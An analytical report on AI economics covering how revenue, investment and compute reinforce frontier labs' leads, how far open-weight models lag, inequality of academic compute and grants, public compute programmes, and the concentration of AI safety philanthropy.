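*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue and the investment it attracts pay for compute, and compute makes the AI better. If each of these effects were strong, a lab that got ahead would tend to stay ahead.

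Frontier labs track revenue by run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Every other company devoted to developing models was below $1 billion when last measured, in late 2025 or 2026.

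You and Bye suggest that the jump in 2026 happened because coding agents became good enough for much wider use around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT similarly raised OpenAI's revenue from about $28 million in 2022 to a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023. The timing is good evidence that better models bring in revenue, but it is harder to say how much, because sales also grow as more companies adopt existing models.

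Anthropic overtook OpenAI in annualized revenue in April 2026, with $30 billion against about $24 billion, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. Epoch AI had predicted that this would happen in the middle of the year. Since each company passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, although Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year when the forecast came out.

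But the two companies count revenue differently. When customers buy Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic books the full price. Epoch AI reports that before 2026 OpenAI booked only 20 per cent of its sales through cloud companies. Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic's April lead would disappear if a quarter of its revenue came through cloud companies, and its July lead only if nearly half did.

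The chips behind these sales made up about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and serving customers took about 40 per cent of its compute spending that year, so the true share may have been close to a quarter. Anthropic could therefore have been tied in April, but by July it was probably ahead by either method.

OpenAI had almost one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic came to earn more. This is evidence against a simple version of the loop, in which the lab with the most compute earns the most. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two labs may have had similar amounts of compute for research.

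### Does revenue attract investors?

Investors pay for the revenue they expect, and their expectations can change quickly. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation from its May funding round. It would also need a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40 to 50 per cent. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by 50 to 60 per cent annually. That is far slower than its recent growth, but few companies of that size have grown so fast.

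Anthropic's valuation also depends on the cost of compute. PitchBook estimates that the company's gross margin was about 44 per cent in the second quarter, and that a margin below 35 per cent would reduce its fair value by 70 to 81 per cent. A fairly small rise in the price of compute could therefore make it much harder for Anthropic to raise money to buy more.

Investors also pay more for each dollar of revenue at some labs than at others. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, about 35 times its run rate, and Anthropic in May at about 21 times. The difference in accounting explains only part of this gap. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) then reported that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because the company had spent so heavily on compute, while Anthropic benefited from a reputation for discipline. So for a time, having more compute made it harder to raise money.

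Small labs can attract investors too. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, went public in January 2026. According to 2025 accounts that Epoch AI took from their listing documents, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and spent $314 million in nine months, while Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and spent $312 million in six months. MiniMax spent roughly six dollars for each dollar of revenue and Z.ai roughly twelve, compared with about three for Anthropic in 2025. Labs this small depend almost entirely on investors continuing to fund them, more so than Anthropic does.

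Revenue helps the two leading labs raise money, but the evidence comes from only two companies during a boom, so it can't show what lenders would do after a bad year. Broadcom has told its shareholders that Anthropic's use of further capacity depends on its continued commercial success, so a slowdown could reduce Anthropic's compute as well as its revenue.

### How quickly does money become compute?

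Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You estimates that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026, up from $30 million in 2017, according to *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*.

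If OpenAI's $50 billion in spending for the year follows its trend of threefold annual growth, the company was spending at a rate of about $55 billion a year in August, when Anthropic's rate was about $40 billion. Anthropic's spending is smaller but has been growing faster, fourfold a year, and would catch up in a little over a year if both trends continued. Such growth rates have never held for long at this size, so that date is unreliable.

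Labs need time to turn money into compute. Anthropic's $131 billion would pay for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate, even without any revenue, yet the company, which had deliberately ordered less than some rivals, ran short of capacity in 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this approach to ordering responsible, while Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand.

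The company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, explained the difficulty in remarks reported by the investment site 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Labs have to order capacity a year or two ahead, and small differences in monthly growth compound into large ones over that time. For example, a company growing 10 per cent a month is about ten times as large after two years, while one growing 12 per cent a month is about fifteen times as large. A lab that orders for 12 per cent growth and gets 10 per cent will have about 50 per cent more capacity than it needs, and Rao warned that buying too much could put a lab out of business.

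Anthropic made up part of the compute shortage by paying more. By late May 2026 it had agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed the fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. If the full $5 billion was for the third quarter, it was half of that quarter's compute bill.

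The Colossus deal moved capacity from a lab with fewer customers to one with more. SpaceXAI had built its data centres to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but renting them out brought in more immediate income. A large stock of chips doesn't by itself start the feedback loop, and a lab with strong demand can rent a rival's chips if it is willing to pay.

The supply of chips limits the labs as a group. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Labs whose spending grows three- or fourfold a year can keep that up only if they get a growing share of the chips or chip production speeds up. Epoch AI thinks a large enough acceleration would require dramatic economic changes, because the world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

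Sources disagree about whether chips or money are scarcer. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in an article about a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three companies rent out AI chips and have to finance data centres before customers pay for them. Epoch AI studied Anthropic, whose suppliers guarantee much of its debt, and concluded that chips are scarcer. Both may be right, since the labs that already have the most money can raise more most easily.

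### Does more compute lead to better models?

The step from more compute to better models is the weakest part of the cycle in which funding attracts more funding. More compute lets a lab train larger models and run more experiments, but the lab also needs good ideas, and ideas spread between companies.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research labour and compute combine:

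software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under the formula, ten times as much research compute with the same labour makes progress 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that AI caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because Anthropic was also adding research compute. The formula's exponents are assumptions, so it shows only that compute could matter a great deal.

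Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute can still compete. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The article considers three ways to close the gap.

Small labs could compete by inventing better methods. Their lack of compute gives them a reason to try risky ideas that save it, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, found several. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some inventions save more on large training runs than on small ones. Large labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Companies with plenty of compute developed modern language models based on the Transformer design, and later reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore expects invention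 to favour the large labs, if it favours anyone.

Small labs can also copy larger ones. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. DeepSeek trained its version with perhaps a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is a rough guess. But a lab that learns a new method today still needs months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were easy. Large labs can copy small ones too, especially those that publish their models.

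The third way, distillation, works best. A lab collects answers from a rival's stronger model and trains its own model on them. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained this way on answers from DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 79.8 per cent. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 per cent, so a very small model falls far short of the original. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in other work. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs by a factor of several, but less than ten.

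If that is right, small labs should stay behind the frontier but not fall far behind, and comparisons of open-weight models with closed ones show roughly this. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs with less compute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released it a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

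Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, with closed models handling tasks about 1.7 times as long. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, finds that the lag shrank from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, credits Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 with cutting the lag from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

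These lags are much shorter than one would expect from a tenfold compute gap. If a model's ability depended only on compute, and frontier compute grew fourfold a year, a lab with a tenth of the compute would be 20 months behind (log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.7 years). If better methods also made compute three times as productive each year, and every lab learned them at once, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year and the lag would be 11 months.

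The observed lag of about four months corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only 1.6-fold under the first assumption and 2.3-fold under the second. A lab with a tenth of a frontier lab's compute would therefore have to make up a factor of four to six by other means, which fits Epoch AI's guess about distillation. Moonshot may have more than a tenth, in which case it had less to make up.

The comparisons probably understate the lag somewhat. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and SemiAnalysis warns that some of the most widely used tests have serious flaws. Still, even a six-month lead would be short compared with the years of extra compute the leading labs have paid for.

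Even a short lead can be worth a lot of money. Epoch AI's overview of AI finances reports that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, though the best Chinese models are just months behind. Part of the reason is that anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. But customers also seem willing to pay far more for the best model, so a lab may profit from extra compute even if rivals match each of its models within months. To do so, it has to keep releasing better models. It could also slow its rivals by offering its strongest models only to selected customers, which would leave rivals less to distil.

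## How much compute and funding do academic groups have, and how unequal are they?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 known AI supercomputers and finds that companies' share of their total performance rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in early 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 to about 15 per cent. Machines with both public and private owners made up the rest.

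Companies' leading machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year, while public ones became 1.9 times as powerful. Over six years that difference compounds to a factor of about eight, and the ratio of private to public capacity changed by the same factor. In March 2025 the largest public machine, El Capitan at the American government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, the data centre near Memphis.

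The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably above 80 per cent.

Universities have much less compute than the public share suggests. That share includes government laboratories, and the dataset leaves out any machine that had less than 1 per cent of the leading machine's performance when it opened. In March 2025 this threshold was about 2,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) describes typical campus clusters as having a few hundred data-centre GPUs.

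If a thousand universities each had 300 A100s (the Nvidia generation before the H100), which is a deliberately generous guess, they would have about 95,000 H100e in total. That is half a per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and about 5 per cent of what OpenAI alone had on that date.

National counts show that campus clusters are also unevenly spread. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found clusters at 55 of 64 universities but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences. Of the 87 clusters, 14 ranked among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and only five of those 14 relied mainly on GPUs. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three users, not all of whom work on AI.

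Some academics get access to more compute by working part-time for a company. Gil and Jha report that these jobs can come with access to clusters of hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, though the academics can't always publish their results. This compute is counted in the companies' totals, so figures for what universities own understate what some professors can use.

### What one researcher can use

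*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed survey of academic hardware, which dates from April 2024. Fifty academics at 35 institutions described what they could use for a single project. Typically, this was four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s, and 41 per cent said their cluster could not run one job across several machines.

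Renting seldom made up the shortfall. Because of the price, 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

Differences between institutions were large even in this small sample. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster. A Swiss respondent expected a national programme to provide H100s for all Swiss universities, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that the programme would have 10,000. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people frustrated with their hardware may have been more likely to answer.

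Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what academics could train on such hardware. Training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days on 64 GPUs. On four A100s it would take 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 days with the best combination of memory and speed optimisations. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days even with those optimisations. So a group could train a small model from scratch in a few weeks, but it would hardly have time to repeat the experiment with ten variations.

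*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on the 2024 survey in November 2026. More recent evidence comes from the hardware that researchers report in their papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that the median language-processing paper of 2025, among those that reported their hardware, used GPUs with a combined peak of 1,248 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That equals the peak of four A100s, or 1.3 H100e, so the typical project had about as much hardware as the survey had found a year earlier.

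The median in 2020 was 91 trillion, which means that it rose almost fourteenfold in five years. OpenAI's compute rose seventeenfold in two.

Comparing compute per researcher is fairer than comparing one academic with a whole company. OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025. If 3,000 researchers shared it, an invented headcount, each would have 300 H100e, more than 200 times as much as four A100s. With three times as many researchers, the ratio would still be about 80.

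### How unequal are research projects?

Chen and colleagues collected 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in the main programmes of three leading language-processing conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. They used a language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper.

To check the extraction, they annotated 400 papers by hand. Two people independently annotated 120 of these and agreed on the GPU type in 91 per cent of cases and on the number of GPUs in 88 per cent. DeepSeek-v3.2 achieved an F1 score of 0.88 for type and number together. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the correct answers it found. The model was therefore roughly as reliable as a second human reader.

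Each paper's GPU capability is then

capability = number of GPUs × peak 16-bit operations per second of each GPU

If a paper described several set-ups, Chen and colleagues used only the largest, to avoid counting the same hardware twice. Eight A100s, at 312 trillion operations a second each, come to about 2,500 trillion. The measure doesn't include how long the GPUs ran, so an afternoon's test and a three-month training run on the same machine count the same.

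In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top 20 per cent of papers accounted for between 83.9 and 89.9 per cent of all reported capability, so the average paper in that group had 21 to 36 times as much as the average paper below it. Few projects used very large clusters, though. Even in 2025, only 11.7 per cent of the papers that gave a GPU count reported nine or more.

The same top fifth of papers received only 27 to 32 per cent of citations and 20 to 33 per cent of paper awards. Chen and colleagues conclude that compute is much more concentrated than impact, but their comparison doesn't show this, because they ranked papers by GPU capability when measuring both. Any quantity looks less concentrated when papers are ranked by something else. The most cited fifth of papers would have a far larger share of citations than 32 per cent.

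The figures show only a weak relationship between GPUs and citations. The top fifth of papers by GPU capability received somewhat more than 20 per cent of citations, or 1.5 to 1.9 times as many per paper as the rest. About 14.5 per cent of these papers were among the most cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others.

Part of that advantage could come from popular topics that need many GPUs, so Chen and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for year, conference, topic, team size and number of organisations. Papers with ten times as much GPU capability ranked 3.52 percentile points higher in citations among papers of the same year and topic (95 per cent confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77). If a paper that used four A100s ranked at the 50th percentile, a similar paper that used forty would be expected to rank between the 53rd and the 54th. Adding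 GPU capability to the model explained only another 0.4 per cent of the variation in rank.

When papers were ranked by citations against a broader field, the rise was only 1.26 points and not clearly different from zero. But in a model of raw citation counts, a tenfold increase in capability was associated with 61 per cent more citations. The results can differ because papers with 500 and 5,000 citations may have almost the same percentile if both are near the top, whereas such papers heavily influence a model of raw counts. Compute may therefore matter little for the typical paper but a good deal for the few that become famous.

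None of this shows that extra GPUs cause extra citations, because well-known groups attract both. When the researchers also adjusted for factors such as the authors' earlier citations, using a slightly smaller sample, the estimate fell from 3.13 to 2.74 points.

### Selective reporting, and why a paper is not a group

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar inequality in papers on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks, at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used 4 GPUs, while the mean was 46 and the standard deviation 933.

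The median is a safer guide to a typical project than the mean, because a standard deviation twenty times the mean implies that a few papers reported very large numbers of GPUs. Only about 16.5 per cent of the papers gave a number of GPUs, so these statistics probably come from around 1,000 papers. In a sample of that size, a single paper with 30,000 GPUs could produce the entire standard deviation and account for 30 of the 46 GPUs in the mean. Such a figure could also be an extraction error.

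The low reporting rate would matter less if the papers that gave a number resembled those that didn't. Hao and colleagues tested this by surveying first authors about 312 papers. The first authors could give a GPU count for 288 of the papers, while human readers found one in only 172 and the language model used for extraction found one in 116.

Published GPU counts were also often too low. Hao and colleagues could compare the published count with the author's own for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the published count in 46 per cent of cases, and fewer in 15 per cent. Some respondents explained that their published counts excluded experiments that didn't make it into the final version.

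In Chen and colleagues' data, 38.5 per cent of papers reported both the type and the number of GPUs. The share rose from about 15 per cent in 2020 to 49 per cent in 2025, so part of the apparent growth in capability could come from a change in who reports. The researchers found that, within a given year, conference and topic, the kind of organisation behind a paper barely predicted whether it reported its hardware. This makes reporting bias less of a worry when comparing companies with universities, but authors with embarrassingly small or commercially sensitive set-ups may still have left out their hardware details.

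Many papers also use a company's chips indirectly. A student might send a million questions to a commercial model, for example, and the paper may report no GPUs. Frontier labs also run their largest experiments without describing them at conferences. Both omissions make compute look more equally distributed in published papers than it is across AI research as a whole.

The two studies differ on whether industry papers use more GPUs. Chen and colleagues found higher capability in papers with at least one industry author, while Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry. Hao and colleagues classified each paper only by its senior author, so a professor's paper with a Google co-author counted as academic. This would make any difference between the two groups harder to detect.

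Neither study measures inequality between research groups, because one group writes many papers. A group with 8 GPUs could complete ten projects one after another, while a group with 80 GPUs could run ten at once on 8 GPUs each. Their papers would report identical hardware, although the second group has ten times as much and finishes ten times as fast. Papers can also overstate a group's hardware. If twenty groups take turns on a cluster of 500 GPUs, each can publish a paper that reports all 500.

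The top fifth's share of 84 to 90 per cent therefore applies to projects, not groups. Finding the figure for groups would require asking them what hardware they own and how many hours they get on shared machines. Any distribution fitted to these data would also describe projects.

### Do grants go to those who already have them?

Most academic AI research depends on public money. Hao and colleagues found that governments funded 85 per cent of the papers that named a type of funder. A group's hardware therefore depends largely on its success in winning grants.

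In the United States, the gap in research spending between the best-funded computing departments and the rest has widened. Allen and Taufer cite a yearly survey of departments that grant doctorates, in which the 90th percentile of research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. But the comparison covers only 57 departments, so the 90th percentile is roughly the spending of the sixth-largest, and a few big awards could have caused much of the increase.

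Spending also varies by state. Allen and Taufer compared how much 146 leading research universities spent on computing research in 2024. The median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to make their research more competitive, and $14.9 million in the other states.

Grants have also become harder to win. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computing research, made about 20 per cent fewer new grants in 2025 with the same total budget, and the success rate for proposals fell from 26 to 19 per cent. Allen and Taufer take this as a sign that money is moving to fewer, larger projects. It could also mean that the agency paid more of each grant up front.

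Scientists who have won grants tend to win more. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, or cumulative advantage, if the first success itself causes the later ones. But able researchers would keep winning even if earlier success didn't help them, so simply comparing winners with losers can't separate the two explanations.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) separates the effect of winning a grant from the effect of the applicant's ability. The main Dutch research funder ranks applicants for a €250,000 early-career grant by their review scores and funds everyone above a certain line. Applicants just above and just below the line have almost the same score, and a slightly stricter reviewer could have reversed their order. The two groups should therefore be equally able on average, so a gap that opens up between them afterwards must come from winning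 the grant.

Two checks support this reasoning. Publications and citations from before the competition show no jump between the narrow losers and the narrow winners. Later success also did not jump between any other neighbouring ranks, as it would if small differences in score reflected real differences in ability.

| | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
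| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Success rate among those who applied | 25% | 44% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After four years, narrow winners of a first grant had received €40,000 more in later grants than narrow losers. After eight years the gap was €180,000, and the winners had received over twice as much in later grants as the losers.

About a third of the gap arose because the narrow losers applied for mid-career grants less often than the winners. If they had applied as often and kept their own success rate of 25 per cent, 15 per cent of them would have won one instead of 10 per cent. The rest of the gap comes from the winners' higher success rate. The winners' publications and citations didn't jump after the first grant, so Bol and colleagues suspect that reviewers were impressed by the grant itself, or that winners had more time to write good proposals.

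The Dutch result seems to be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with fourteen funding programmes in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26 per cent of early winners and 15 per cent of early losers won a later grant. Close to the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the overall difference therefore came from differences between the applicants. Early winners also applied again more often but did not get better review scores. This supports Bol and colleagues' point that losers stop applying, but counts against their suspicion that reviewers favour past winners.

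The advantage may also fade. *Early-career setback and future career impact* followed American scientists who narrowly won or missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research. Those who missed out received $290,000 less from the agency over the next five years, but the difference disappeared in the five years after that.

Cumulative advantage in grants is thus probably real but modest, and it can't explain most of the inequality between groups. None of the three studies covers AI research specifically. The effect could be stronger there, because a group can use a grant to buy a GPU server that produces preliminary results for its next proposal, but nobody has yet tested this with applicants who narrowly missed a grant.

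### How much do public programmes add?

Public computing programmes could reduce this inequality, because they give groups time on large machines without charging for it. In the United States, the NSF's ACCESS programme allocates supercomputer time in tiers, with quick approval for small requests and competitive review for large ones. A pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which also offers datasets and models, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

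Allen and Taufer report that researchers at leading research universities made up 71 per cent of users of the national machines between 2014 and 2023, and used about three quarters of the computing time. These universities also do much of the country's research, so the figures don't prove that the allocation is unfair, but they suggest that free access has done little to shift computing towards smaller institutions.

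The allocation rules may be part of the reason. Gil and Jha explain that applicants for large allocations must describe the planned work and its expected results. This suits a climate simulation better than AI research, where a failed experiment can change the whole plan. AI researchers also work towards conference deadlines, and a long queue just before a deadline can make them miss it. Many groups therefore prefer a small cluster of their own, even though their doctoral students then have to maintain it.

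Funding for academic compute is tiny next to a frontier lab's spending. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version of NAIRR. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. The award covers operations but not the machines, so the comparison somewhat understates NAIRR's total cost.

Europe has spent more. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) puts the budget of EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, at about €7 billion ($7.5 billion) for 2021 to 2027. The EU's AI factories, which offer computing time and technical help to researchers and companies, are built around EuroHPC's machines. Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter was $9.9 billion, more than EuroHPC's seven-year budget.

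The gap in chips is just as wide. JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equivalent to one H100e. Isambard-AI, which opened the same year as the largest machine in the United Kingdom's AI Research Resource, has 5,448. The two machines have 1.4 and 0.3 per cent as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The 10,000 H100s for Swiss universities equal 0.6 per cent, a large share for a country of nine million people.

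All these machines serve many projects at once, some of them unrelated to AI. But even a thousandth of JUPITER would be a large improvement for a group that otherwise has four A100s. Public programmes can make academic groups much better off, and more equal to one another, without visibly narrowing the gap with industry.

### Do academics want more compute?

Many academics say compute isn't their main problem. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, about two thirds of them at universities. Asked about their most significant project, 90 per cent rated talent as very or extremely important to its success, and 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, and a fifth would first buy compute.

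Researchers said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project. But GPU-hours count old and new GPUs equally, so academics may still have used much less computing power.

The survey took place before ChatGPT's release, and needs have grown since. Two years later, 66 per cent of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents rated their satisfaction with their clusters at three out of five or lower. That sample was much smaller and less carefully selected, and a score of three could mean that a respondent was fairly content.

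A more basic objection is that researchers choose projects that fit the compute they have. In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research* (2024), two of the researchers who ran the survey said they thought this was the key to their results, because academics without much compute had already settled into fields that don't need it and so had little reason to worry. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Gil and Jha also report that the available hardware influences what academics study.

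Other evidence fits this explanation. Bianchini and colleagues found that only about 1 per cent of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged the use of a supercomputer, although their method missed about a third of such cases. In the survey by Gelles and colleagues, the researchers who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, and academics in that group worried more than anyone else.

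If researchers have adapted in this way, the survey can't show how much science is lost to the shortage, because a researcher who never considered training a large model has no abandoned project to report. But the adaptation isn't necessarily harmful. Plenty of good questions need only a few GPUs, and academics may be wise to leave the expensive questions to companies.

Gelles and colleagues warn that if the heaviest users are the keenest to get more, a programme that offers compute to everyone could widen the gap between them and the rest. Funders could use the near-winner method to test whether more compute would also change what lighter users study, by comparing groups that narrowly won a large compute allocation with groups that narrowly missed one. If the winners moved to topics that need more compute, the low level of concern in the 2022 survey would look more like adaptation to limited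 compute than a lack of need.

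## How are money and compute for safety research divided?

Like university groups, safety research groups outside the labs depend on grants, but most of the money comes from private donors. Governments fund some of the work, and the labs pay for their own safety teams. Only the donors publish enough to show how concentrated the money is.

### Who funds research outside the labs

Manifund, a website where people can fund safety projects directly, publishes the fullest list of donors, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its 1 November version lists these amounts, in millions of dollars. Many are best guesses from public information.

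| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
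| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Funded by Jaan Tallinn, and since 2026 also by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with several donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund with several donors, for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
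| GTR AI Safety Fund | Funded by the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Open funding platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune that Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. It gave 72 per cent of the listed total for 2025, and the Herfindahl index is

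H = 0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002² ≈ 0.54

An index of 0.54 is equivalent to 1.8 funders of equal size. Coefficient alone contributes 0.52 of that, so errors in the smaller funders' figures would barely change it. On the amounts expected for 2026, Coefficient's share falls to 54 per cent and the index to 0.33, equivalent to 3.0 equal funders. Even then, safety philanthropy is more concentrated across the thirteen funders in the table than compute is across the five frontier labs, where the index is 0.22.

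Much of the fall between the two years depends on the OpenAI Foundation, whose $250 million is one of the least reliable figures in the table. Without that sum, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62 per cent and the index 0.42. In June 2026 Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants from its AI resilience programme, which he runs. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By November the Foundation had not published a list of these grants, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to safety research.

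The Foundation could give far more to safety research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its grants in 2025 at about $41 million. Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 American community organisations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), which is why the table shows zero for the Foundation. If it spent 1 per cent of its holdings on safety research each year, it would give about $1.7 billion, nearly as much as all thirteen funders together expect to give in 2026.

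### Forecasts, commitments and missing grants

Manifund calculated the 2025 figure by adding up the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, $324.3 million from one for AI and $85.0 million from one for global catastrophic risks. The total could be too high because the second fund can also pay for work on catastrophes unrelated to AI, or too low because the public database leaves out some AI grants. The total also changes because Coefficient re-dates or reclassifies grants after publishing them. The second fund's 2025 figure fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks.

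Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a different total for 2025 of $351 million, which covers technical safety research, security and efforts to bring people into the field. With this figure, Coefficient's share falls to 69 per cent and the index to 0.50. Astralis has no entry for 2025, but it distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it gave $30 million of that in 2025, and Coefficient gave $351 million, the index would be 0.45. Coefficient remains dominant under any of these assumptions.

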